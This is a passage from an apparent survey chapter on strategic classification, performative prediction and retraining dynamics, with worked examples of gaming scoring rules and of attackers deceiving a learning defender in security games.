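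The estimated costs for the behaviors hardest to fake run into the millions and beyond, but they should not be taken literally. The units differ (a text is not comparable to a second of average call length), and the estimation method pushes costs upward when the response is faint. A huge estimate means that people did not noticeably respond to the payments on offer within a week. They might find a way given more time or money. To allow for this, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), asked focus groups for the most effective tricks and discussed them with every participant at the start.

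People also differed in how well they could game the app. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9 percent easier, but most of the variation had no visible cause. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as the participant at the 10th. Hidden differences like these make a signal less informative.

### What disclosure cost

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high-income earner. The team computed some payments with a standard LASSO rule and others with a robust rule that accounted for the measured costs. Each rule used at most three features so it would fit on a small screen. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders to try out different behavior.

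For income, the standard formula added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and added a small amount for texts received. The robust formula added 0.54 cents for each call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

The researchers compared each payment with what the person would have received if the app's predictions had been correct. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of the mistake, across all the traits the app predicted.

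| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3 percent higher than the hidden standard rule's, compared with about 8 percent in the 2020 version of the study. The disclosed robust rule did about 11 percent worse than its own hidden version.

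With the formulas disclosed, the robust rule's advantage over the standard one was statistically significant across all traits, but not for income alone. The 23 percent figure is less certain. In an appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the comparison using only people whom the app had never paid for the behaviors in the formula. In this group, the disclosed robust rule still had a lower error than the disclosed standard one ($4.11 versus $4.68). But the hidden standard rule had an error of $5.12, so disclosure no longer appeared to do any harm. The $5.12 estimate is very noisy and doesn't overturn the main result, but it is a reason not to apply the 23 percent figure to other settings.

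The appendix also notes that the team favored traits for which the two rules differed, which probably made the robust rule look better than it would have on randomly chosen traits. Phone use was also a weak guide, accounting for less than 3 percent of the variation in income.

The cost estimates did not have to be exact. The model predicted that disclosure would push the standard rule's error to $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, yet it correctly predicted which rule would hold up better. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are very easy to game. Even guesses may help somewhat. When 171 people, most of them online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a robust rule built on these guesses did substantially better than the standard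 rule for income but made almost no difference for intelligence.

### The case for hiding the rule

The Kenyan results also show why so many institutions keep their rules secret. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded when participants did not know it, compared with 75.4 percent when they did. Without the formula, people trying to look rich mostly did the wrong things, and a standard rule performed about as well as a robust one.

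Uncertainty can discourage manipulation even among people who roughly know the rule. Faking always takes effort or money, while the reward depends on guessing correctly. Björkegren and colleagues point out that this deters people who dislike risk. People who care only about the average payoff will fake just as much under a vague rule as under a clear one with the same expected reward.

But the experiment's conditions favored secrecy. The challenges lasted a week, and nobody who had seen a formula for a trait later faced a hidden one for the same trait. A lender's rule stays in use for longer, and rejected applicants tell each other what they've learned. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a digital lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection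 regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

### The price of opacity

Hiding a classification rule can also make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, studies people who do not know the rule and respond to an estimate of it. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the rule's error when people respond to their estimate, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. If the difference is positive, publishing the rule would reduce error.

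The college example shows how secrecy can either increase or reduce errors. As before, the true standard is 60, and applicants will fake up to 10 points if they expect it to get them in. The table shows how many of the 1,000 applicants the college misjudges.

| What applicants believe | Cutoff is really 60 | Cutoff is really 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No idea, so nobody fakes | 0 | 100 |
| 2 points too low | 0 | 100 |
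| Exactly right | 100 | 0 |
| 2 points too high | 80 | 20 |

A college with a cutoff of 60 benefits from secrecy, because its rule works only if people do not respond to it. A college with a cutoff of 70 has already allowed for 10 points of faking, so it needs qualified applicants with true scores below 70 to fake a 70. If they believe the cutoff is 68, those with true scores from 60 to 68 fake a 68, and those between 68 and 70 see no need to fake. The college then rejects all 100 qualified applicants with true scores below 70, just as it would if they knew nothing about the cutoff.

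Ghalme and colleagues give a condition for when the price is positive. Let E be the set of people who would get a different decision if they knew the rule, and let ε be the classifier's error when everyone knows it. Of the people in E, opacity corrects at most a share ε of the whole population, since no more than that were misjudged in the first place. Everyone else in E goes from a right decision to a wrong one. Opacity therefore increases the error by at least P(E) − 2ε, and the price is positive whenever

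P(E) > 2ε

For the college with a cutoff of 70, ε is zero, so any misunderstanding that changes a decision does harm. The college with a cutoff of 60 has an ε of 10 percent. A belief two points too low changes 10 percent of its decisions, which is less than 2ε, and all the changes are corrections. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous for a designer who has followed the advice of strategic classification and built a rule that is accurate after people respond to it.

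### Applicants who learn from earlier rules

Designers rarely keep one rule forever, and people who cannot see the current rule often know the previous ones, as when a university publishes last year's cutoffs. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyzed a designer who judges applicants one at a time, learns after each decision whether it was right, and may then change the rule. When the current rule is hidden, each applicant responds to a weighted average of the past rules. The most recent of these has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

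They counted the mistakes a designer makes in the worst case before she finds a rule that works. With published rules, the best deterministic method makes a number of mistakes proportional to

k_out · L

where k_out is the largest number of different profiles that any one applicant could present. L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of cases could force on the best deterministic learner if nobody manipulated. With hidden rules, the guarantee they prove is worse by a factor of up to about

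k_in / (1 − γ)

where k_in is the largest number of different true profiles that could end up looking the same. If γ is 0.9 and up to five kinds of applicant can present the same profile, the factor is 50. They also proved that each part of it is unavoidable in some cases, though not that both parts always apply together.

The k_in part arises because hidden rules lead people to manipulate their features and still be rejected. An applicant who can see that nothing will get her accepted has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees her true features and, if the rejection was a mistake, sees that too. An applicant who is guessing may disguise herself and be rejected anyway, and the designer then can't tell which of the k_in possible profiles she started with. The other part comes from the applicants' memory. When γ is close to 1, they keep responding to rules the designer abandoned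 long ago, so an improved rule takes time to work.

These are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule available to the designer would make no mistakes once everyone responded to it. They also exclude the main benefit of secrecy, because they assume that applicants always have past rules to respond to and never give up trying. The Kenyan participants, by contrast, had no past formulas to study. Together, the results favor secrecy for a rule that is used briefly, is accurate for unmanipulated behavior and leaves few traces from which outsiders could learn it. They favor disclosure for a rule that already accounts for manipulation, or one that the designer keeps revising while old versions circulate.

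### A formula that reached some people in Colombia

A partial leak can be worse than full secrecy or disclosure. The college can avoid every mistake if nobody knows its cutoff or if everybody does, but when only half the applicants know it and fake, any cutoff from 60 to 70 produces 50 mistakes. The leak creates the hidden differences in gaming ability that Frankel and Kartik described, even if everyone would otherwise be equally good at gaming.

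Something similar happened in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for social programs. Municipalities conducted the interviews for the scores. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that after local officials received the scoring formula, scores began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cutoff. Björkegren and colleagues summarize the manipulation as amounting to 7 percent of the National Health and Social Security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families hiding assets and of "borrowing and lending children" to make a household look poorer.

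The timing and position of the jump make disclosure the likely cause, since honest scores would not be expected to cluster at an administrative cutoff. But different people did the faking here than in the Kenyan case. A family has to move its furniture to look poorer, whereas an official who fills in the form can change any answer with almost no effort. A robust rule would not have helped much against such officials, because it works by shifting weight to features that are hard to fake, and they could fake every feature easily.

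## Retraining on data that the model itself has changed

When a predictor stops working, the organization using it usually collects fresh data and retrains the model. It rarely measures how hard each feature is to fake, which the researchers in Nairobi did. Retraining can correct for a seasonal shift, but people who react to a model will also react to its replacement, so the fresh data may be out of date soon after the new model goes into use. Repeated retraining may settle on one model, though not necessarily a good one, or the model may change more with every round.

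### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who founded the study of performative prediction, describe the whole reaction with a single function, the distribution map D. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a scoring rule. Then D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that will appear once that model is in use. In strategic classification, D(θ) reflects everyone's best response to the published rule. The map can also describe reactions that involve no manipulation. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

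The strength of the reaction is the map's sensitivity, ε. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the data do not depend on the model and ordinary machine learning applies. If ε is small, similar models produce similar data.

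Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on an example z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. In the language of games, it is the best choice for a leader who knows how her followers will respond. A performatively stable model θ_S meets a different condition. It is the best fit to the data that appear when θ_S is in use:

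θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

The comparison for stability keeps the data fixed at D(θ_S), whereas the comparison for optimality gives every model its own data.

### A bank that gains by exaggerating

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic fits a bank with two kinds of borrower, risky and safe, each of whom either defaults or repays. The bank predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for risky borrowers and 0.5 − θ for safe ones, and sets interest rates accordingly. Suppose that the actual probability for risky borrowers is

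0.65 + 0.25θ

and that for safe borrowers it is 0.35 − 0.25θ. The bank scores each prediction by its squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0.

| θ | Predicted defaults, risky borrowers | Actual defaults, risky borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The first row is the best fit to data from a time when the bank predicted 50 percent for everyone. The model with θ = 0.20 is stable because its predictions match the outcomes they produce. The model with θ = 0.30 is optimal, although it overstates the danger from risky borrowers and understates the danger from safe ones. Its exaggerated predictions push outcomes in both groups closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

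Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". A bank that moves from 0.20 to 0.30 does worse at learning, since its error would rise from 0.210 to 0.220 if borrowers behaved as before. But the change in their behavior lowers the error by 0.015, to 0.205. More of the risky borrowers default as a result, a harm that the bank's loss function does not include.

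### Two runs of retraining

Retraining begins with some model θ₀. The designer deploys it, waits for people to respond, collects data from D(θ₀) and fits a new model θ₁ to those data. She then deploys θ₁ and repeats the process. In general,

θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

A stable model is one that this procedure returns unchanged.

In the simplest case, the model is a single number, an estimate of the average of some quantity. If the loss is squared error, the best fit is the mean of the latest data. The table shows two runs in which the mean changes in response to the estimate.

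| Round | Estimate when the mean is 10 + 0.5θ | Estimate when the mean is 10 − 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | −4.88 |

In the first run, people follow the estimate halfway. The stable estimate is 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and each round halves the remaining distance to it. In the second run, people move against the estimate and overreact. This run also has a stable estimate, 10/2.2 or about 4.55, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2, so the estimates swing more and more widely around it.

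### Why weak reactions let retraining settle

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola ½γθ². The loss must also be β-smooth, which means that its slope in θ changes by at most β when the model or a data point moves by one unit. If

ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and after t rounds

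‖θ_t − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. Sensitivity limits the distance between their data distributions to εd. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any model then differs between the two distributions by at most βεd. Retraining fits a new model to each distribution. At the second new model, the average loss on the second distribution has zero slope, so the average loss on the first has a slope of at most βεd. Strong convexity makes the slope on the first distribution grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the first new model, so the two new models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart.

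If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so every other model moves closer to it. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Only the first run meets this condition, since it has ε = 0.5 and the second has ε = 1.2.

Every assumption in the theorem is necessary. For instance, if the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the permitted range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the estimates alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

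They also simulated retraining on 18,357 real credit records. The simulated borrowers changed three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, but their chance of default stayed the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when it was large. Only the smallest value tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition, so the condition appears to be stricter than necessary.

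### Strong reactions and mixtures of models

When ε exceeds γ/β, a stable model can still exist, as the second run shows, but finding it may be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proved in 2026 that the general problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. The problem is hard even when the loss is quadratic and the response is continuous, where a stable model is just a fixed point of the response, of the kind that the 1954 theorem on public forecasts guarantees. The difficulty comes from having to estimate many quantities at once.

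The second run converges if the designer fits each new estimate to all the data collected so far, not just the latest batch. The estimates are then 0, 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48 and so on, approaching 4.55, because the old data keep her from overshooting.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a much broader result for any no-regret method, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. If a designer runs such a method for many rounds and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable for every distribution map, including discontinuous ones. This is because stability, like regret, compares the mixture with fixed alternatives on the data that the mixture produced.

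A designer who must wait months for each response has time for only a few rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives methods for finding stable mixtures in few deployments. It also shows that the existence of such mixtures follows directly from the minimax theorem, the same result that yields Holmes and Moriarty's mixed strategies.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

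Retraining can lead the college from the earlier sections to a poor rule. Suppose there are ten applicants at each whole score from 0 to 99 and, as before, the true standard is 60 and applicants can fake up to ten points. After each round the college learns who was qualified, and it changes its cutoff only if another would have made fewer mistakes on the latest data.

At a cutoff of 60, the 100 applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 all show a 60, as do the ten who really scored 60. In these data, a cutoff of 61 would have produced only ten mistakes, so the college adopts it. Applicants then fake a 61, and the college uses the new data to raise the cutoff to 62. The cutoff keeps rising until it reaches 65, where 50 unqualified and 60 qualified applicants all show a 65. In these data, a cutoff of 66 would replace 50 mistakes with 60, so the college stays at 65.

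If the college had published a cutoff of 66 anyway, the qualified applicants would have faked a 66 and the number of mistakes would have fallen to 40. With a cutoff of 70, there would have been no mistakes. The college never finds this out, because it only has data on how people behave under a cutoff of 65.

Checking whether a model is stable is therefore much easier than checking whether it is optimal. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a designer can test for stability by collecting current data and checking whether another model fits it better. Testing for optimality would require data that other models would have produced. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and doesn't learn how the same ideas would fare elsewhere.

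They also proved that retraining can converge to the worst model available. Their example is abstract, but the numbers could describe a bus company. Suppose that running θ buses attracts 0.8θ units of ridership, that the company can run at most 10 buses, and that its profit is

θ × ridership − ½θ²

With 10 buses, ridership is 8 and profit is 30. If ridership stayed at 8, the best number of buses would be 8, which should raise profit to 32. The company cuts to 8 buses, but ridership falls to 6.4 and profit drops to 19.2. The best number for the new ridership is 6.4 buses, counting part-time buses as fractions. Each cut is correct for the latest ridership, but repeated cuts shrink the service toward zero, which is the only stable point and the one with the lowest profit. The theorem's conditions hold throughout, with ε = 0.8 and a threshold of 1.

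Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The weaker the reaction, the smaller this bound. For the bus company, L is as large as 10, so the bound is 16, which is too large to rule anything out.

To do better, a designer has to anticipate reactions, which means deploying some models that look worse on current data and recording what happens. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose estimating the distribution map from these trials, then choosing the best model under that estimate. This is efficient if the map has a simple form, such as when each data point shifts in proportion to θ. If the designer assumes the wrong form, she may optimize the model for a population that doesn't exist.

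### When the model changes faster than the people

In all of these examples, people finish responding before the designer changes the model. Many online platforms now retrain much faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers a spam filter that its operator retrains every couple of hours, while spammers redesign their messages once a week. For most of the week, a new message faces filters that have already been retrained on it. A sensible spammer will therefore ignore the current filter and choose the message that leads to the most favorable filter after retraining.

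The spammer has become the leader of the Stackelberg game, and the filter's operator has become the follower. Zrnic and colleagues proved that when one side adapts much faster than the other and both learn competently, play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return once fares have risen. The drivers rely on the algorithm responding correctly to the supply it measures.

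Following is not always a disadvantage. Zrnic and colleagues analyzed a linear regression in which people want high predictions and can raise their features by a limited amount. In a version with one feature, let the outcome be y = x plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone can raise x by the same amount m, up to 2, and the designer predicts w times the feature that she observes. Her model has no constant term with which to subtract the increase, so the best weight for a given m is

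w = 1/(1 + m²)

If the designer moves slowly, people take w as given and raise the feature by the full 2, so she sets w to 0.2. Each person gains 0.4 in predicted outcome, and her average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is 0.8. If she retrains quickly, the people lead instead, knowing that more manipulation will reduce the weight. Their gain from raising the feature by m is m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1, so they stop there and gain 0.5. Her error falls to 0.5. Both sides are better off when the people lead, because people then manipulate less to keep the weight from falling.

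In a zero-sum game, the follower never does worse than she would as leader, because she sees the other side's move before choosing her own. A predictor facing an outright enemy might therefore do best to retrain as often as possible, provided that the enemy's move stays in place while she responds and until both sides' losses are counted. She loses this advantage if the enemy behaves one way while the model trains and another way afterward.

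### What a deceiver does differently

The convergence theorem assumes that the response changes smoothly with the forecast, and an opponent who does the reverse of each forecast violates this assumption. If the opponent causes an event when its forecast probability θ is below one half and prevents it otherwise, retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, and every forecast is as wrong as possible. The response can also jump without an adversary, as in Farina and Perdomo's example of schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

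Their mixtures remain stable in such cases, but stability helps little against this opponent. A forecaster who averages all past outcomes ends up forecasting about one half, with a squared error near 0.25. She has no regret, because no constant forecast would have done better on the same outcomes, but she still cannot tell what the opponent will do next.

The basic theory also assumes that the population has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same D(θ) both times. But a spammer who has beaten a filter once will probably beat it sooner the second time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes versions of the theory that replace this assumption with a transition map, which computes the new data from the current model and the previous data. In these versions, retraining still converges under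 conditions similar to those of the original theorem.

Some kinds of memory even help retraining converge. Suppose half the population keeps its old behavior in each round and only the other half responds to the current model. Starting from data with a mean of 0, the run that diverged under 10 − 1.2θ now goes 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55. But memory in this example means that people are slow to change, whereas a deceiver uses memory to choose what to do next.

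Kehrenberg and colleagues describe progress on several other assumptions. When the loss is not convex, as in most neural networks, researchers can guarantee only that retraining reaches a model that small adjustments would barely improve on the data that results from deploying it. When several organizations deploy models to the same population, their joint retraining can become chaotic. If people adapt over years and the designer has to learn from real deployments, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. They also consider existing work on people who only partly understand the model inconclusive.

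Evidence from practice is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, since building one would require deploying many models and waiting for the population to respond to each. Most experiments, like the credit simulation, combine real records with a reaction the researchers wrote themselves, so their choice of ε largely decides whether retraining converges.

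The literature is least useful on planning. Distribution maps and transition maps are fixed rules that turn the current model into data, and they don't represent goals beyond the present round. The survey shows that attacks on finished models fit this description, because an attacker computes each alteration from the model in use. It assigns to a neighboring field the research on groups that coordinate their data to change what a model learns. The ride-sharing drivers belong there too, because they log off, giving up fares now to change the price they will get later. A fixed response to the current price would not lead them to do this.

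## Teaching the learner a false opponent

The ride-sharing drivers have to act together to mislead the pricing algorithm, but a single opponent can mislead a predictor that learns from his behavior. If he acts for a while as someone with different aims would, the predictor infers the wrong aims, even though he hasn't tampered with any records.

Researchers have studied this mostly in security games, the model used to schedule airport and coast guard patrols. To commit to the best random schedule, the defender has to know how much the attacker values each target. If she doesn't know, she can try a series of schedules and see where he strikes. Computer scientists have designed efficient algorithms for this search, but they rely on the attacker responding to every schedule according to his real aims.

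### One guard and two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of an attacker misleading a defender who is learning about him. The defender has one guard to protect two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if the guard stops it. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack is worth 0.

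Suppose the guard is at A with probability c and at B the rest of the time. The attacker expects 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B, so he prefers A as long as c is below 3/4. The defender can find this threshold by trial. He attacks A at c = 0.6, B at 0.8, and A again at 0.7, and further trials narrow the interval around 3/4. At exactly 3/4 he is indifferent. The usual convention is that he then attacks the target she would prefer, in this case A, because she could make him prefer A by guarding it very slightly less.

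Now suppose he behaves from the start as if A were worth only 1. At c = 0.6 he attacks B, although he expects 1.2 from A and only 0.6 from B. This persuades the defender that she is guarding A too heavily, and her search ends at c = 1/2. An attacker who valued the targets equally would be indifferent there, so this attacker can choose A without revealing that he values it more.

| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
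|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Attacker who acts as if A were worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The lie doubles both his payoff and her loss. These figures exclude each side's gains and losses during the search, assuming that the search is short and the defender uses the resulting schedule for a long time.

### Why consistent imitation looks like honesty

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, named this behavior imitative deception. The deceiver picks a false type, meaning a full list of what each outcome is supposedly worth to him, and consistently acts as an opponent of that type would, so the learner learns the false type.

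The defender cannot expose a deceptive attacker by watching him for longer. He responds to every schedule she tries exactly as an honest attacker with equal values would, so no statistical test of his behavior can distinguish the two. More trials only make her more confident of the wrong answer if she trusts what she sees. If she knows that attackers lie, the trials don't help her tell which type he is, and if she first thought the two types were equally likely, she should still think so at the end.

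Checking the data doesn't help either. An engineer can spot the spammers' false reports by reading the messages. Gan, Guo and colleagues relate their problem to this sort of data poisoning, but the defender's records contain no false entries, because the attacker really did attack B. Some remedies for poisoning discard examples that disagree with the majority, but they require most of the data to come from honest sources, and here one opponent supplies all of it.

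A more accurate learner can be easier to deceive. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who sets incentives in each round using her estimate of a number that only the follower knows. She estimates it from noisy observations of his actions. Suppose his number is 5 and he would be better off if she believed it was 6. He can shift each action by the same amount to produce the observations that a follower with a 6 would produce. His imitation works more reliably if she is better at recognizing a real 6.

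The shifts cost him something in each round, and the model puts a budget C on the expected total of their squares. Güçlü and colleagues proved that over T rounds, the leader's total loss from not knowing the number must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to

max{ log T, min(C, T) }

They also found a learning rule whose loss grows no faster. If the follower cannot manipulate, the loss grows like log T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. If his manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, the average loss never disappears. Manipulation does not always hurt her. In one of their examples, a small amount of it partly canceled a bias in her learning rule.

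### The lie that leads back to maximin

The false values in the two-target example, 1 for each target, were chosen to make the game look zero-sum to the defender. She learned to spend half her time at each target, which is the maximin strategy she could have worked out before the first attack. It limits her expected loss to 1/2 wherever the attacker strikes.

Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that throughout this class of games, as in the example, an attacker who can claim any type has no better lie than one that leads the defender to her maximin strategy. Whatever type she believes she faces, she won't choose a schedule that she expects to give her less than her maximin value, because she can always secure that value. So she must guard the target that the liar ends up attacking at least heavily enough to give her that value. In the example this means guarding it at least half the time, so he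 can't get more than 3/2 from A or 1/2 from B. If he claims to be playing a zero-sum game, she gives every target only this minimum, and he can attack the one he likes best.

If the maximin strategy gives every target partial protection, every optimal lie leads the defender to play it. To tell the zero-sum lie, the attacker needs to know only what the targets are worth to the defender. The defender will also find this lie easy to believe, since security agencies expect attackers who simply want to do damage.

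The image classifiers that Ehrenberg and colleagues tested did better when their designers knew that the opponent had narrow aims. An attacker with narrow aims therefore has a reason to hide them by posing as an outright enemy. A defender who takes his behavior at face value will choose the same strategy she would have chosen without any data. She is no worse off than she would have been without the data, as long as he keeps up the pose.

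### Bluffs in other games

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to every Stackelberg game with finitely many options in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. They proved that a deceptive follower can bring about a combination of the leader's strategy and his own response if and only if it gives the leader at least her maximin value.

A follower could respond as agreed to the strategy he wants the leader to play, and respond to every other strategy in the way that hurts her most. No alternative then gives her more than her maximin value, so she settles on the strategy he wants. But such behavior may not fit any fixed set of preferences, and a careful leader could notice that. Birmpas and colleagues showed how the follower can quickly compute a false table of payoffs that leads to the same outcome. If he acts on that table, he appears to be a rational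 player with unusual preferences.

One of their examples can be read as a negotiation. The follower can negotiate or walk away. If he negotiates, the leader can bargain hard, which gives her 1 and him 0, or give way, which gives her 0 and him 1. If he walks away, she gets 0 and he gets α from an outside offer. Her best strategy is to bargain hard with probability 1 − α, which leaves him just enough to stay. If α is 0.01, she gets 0.99 and he gets 0.01. But if he acts as if his outside offer were worth 0.99, he gets 0.99 and she gets 0.01. The limit on the damage doesn't protect her here, because he can always walk away, which makes her maximin value 0.

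Sometimes the leader also gains from the follower's lie. Gan, Xu and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If the follower acts as if he preferred mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating and both get −1 instead of −2.

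A leader can also deceive a follower who learns. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers followers who discover their payoffs by trial and favor options that might still turn out to be best. The leader's play determines the payoffs they see, and in a certain class of games she can use this to earn more than she could from any fixed commitment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if this kind of advantage for the leader does not vanish over time. Algorithms with no "swap regret", a stricter standard than having no ordinary regret, are not manipulable.

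### Committing to a policy

The lie in the two-target example works because the defender always plays the best schedule for the type she has learned. Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that she commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a schedule to each type she might learn. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

In the example, a very small change removes the incentive to lie. If the defender learns that both targets are worth 1, she guards A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent, and leaves the guard idle for the remaining 1 percent. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would now attack B, where he expects 0.51 instead of 0.50. The impostor has to attack B too to keep up the imitation, so he also gets only 0.51. He would get 0.75 by being honest, so he no longer lies, and her loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Against an attacker who really values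 the targets equally, the change raises her loss by 0.01.

She should cut the guard at B only when she learns of the type that he might falsely claim. If she made the cut in every case, guarding A 75 percent of the time and B 24 percent, the honest attacker would switch to B, where he would expect 0.76 instead of 0.75, and her loss would rise to 0.76. If he could claim any value for A between 1 and 3, she would need a single policy that deters every such lie.

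The policy separates honest attackers from impostors as the schooling requirement separates workers in Spence's job market model. An attacker with equal values is willing to attack B, but an impostor would lose most of his gain by doing so.

The policy also works only if the defender can commit to it. Once it has made attackers honest, she can believe one who seems to value the targets equally, and she would then do slightly better by guarding each target half the time. If attackers expect her to do that, they benefit from lying again. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, describe a related problem that economists call the ratchet effect. When a principal cannot promise how it will use what it learns, an agent produces less than it could, to avoid a more demanding schedule later.

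Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example in which rangers protect two conservation areas from a poacher whose aims change with black-market prices. The rangers' average payoff would be 0.25 against an honest poacher, but it is 0 if he imitates a poacher with different aims and they believe him. It is also 0 if they ignore his behavior and play the single schedule that is best on average. With the right policy they average 0.2475, almost as much as against an honest poacher.

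Gan, Guo and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the best policy in security games with a finite list of possible types. The problem is harder in general Stackelberg games. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best possible payoff when there are k types. The problem becomes easy again if the leader may choose at random among several outcomes for each type and requires that honesty be every type's best choice. Randomizing can also raise the leader's payoff. In a game with three types of poacher, it lets the rangers get 2/3 instead of at most 1/3.

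Randomizing also helps a defender who can't list the possible types. When an attacker of the type she has learned would be indifferent between several targets, she can choose at random which one to steer him toward. This lowers an impostor's payoff without affecting an honest attacker's. In the two-target example, an even chance of having to attack A or B would reduce the impostor's payoff from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than he would get by being honest. The method therefore weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

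### How much the policies recover

Both groups tested their policies on randomly generated games in which a program computed the attacker's best lie. For each attacker type, Gan, Guo and colleagues divided the defender's payoff under her policy by what she would have earned against an honest attacker, and they scored the policy by its lowest ratio. They did not score it by her lowest payoff because no policy can earn more than the maximin value against a truly zero-sum attacker, so even a defender who believed every lie would get the best possible score.

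In games with up to 50 targets and 100 random attacker types, a defender who ignored the possibility of lies lost very little. When the list of types also included the zero-sum one, she did far worse than a defender with the best policy, who sometimes did nearly as well as against an honest attacker. The games with the zero-sum type are more realistic for a security agency, which can rarely rule out an attacker who only wants to do damage.

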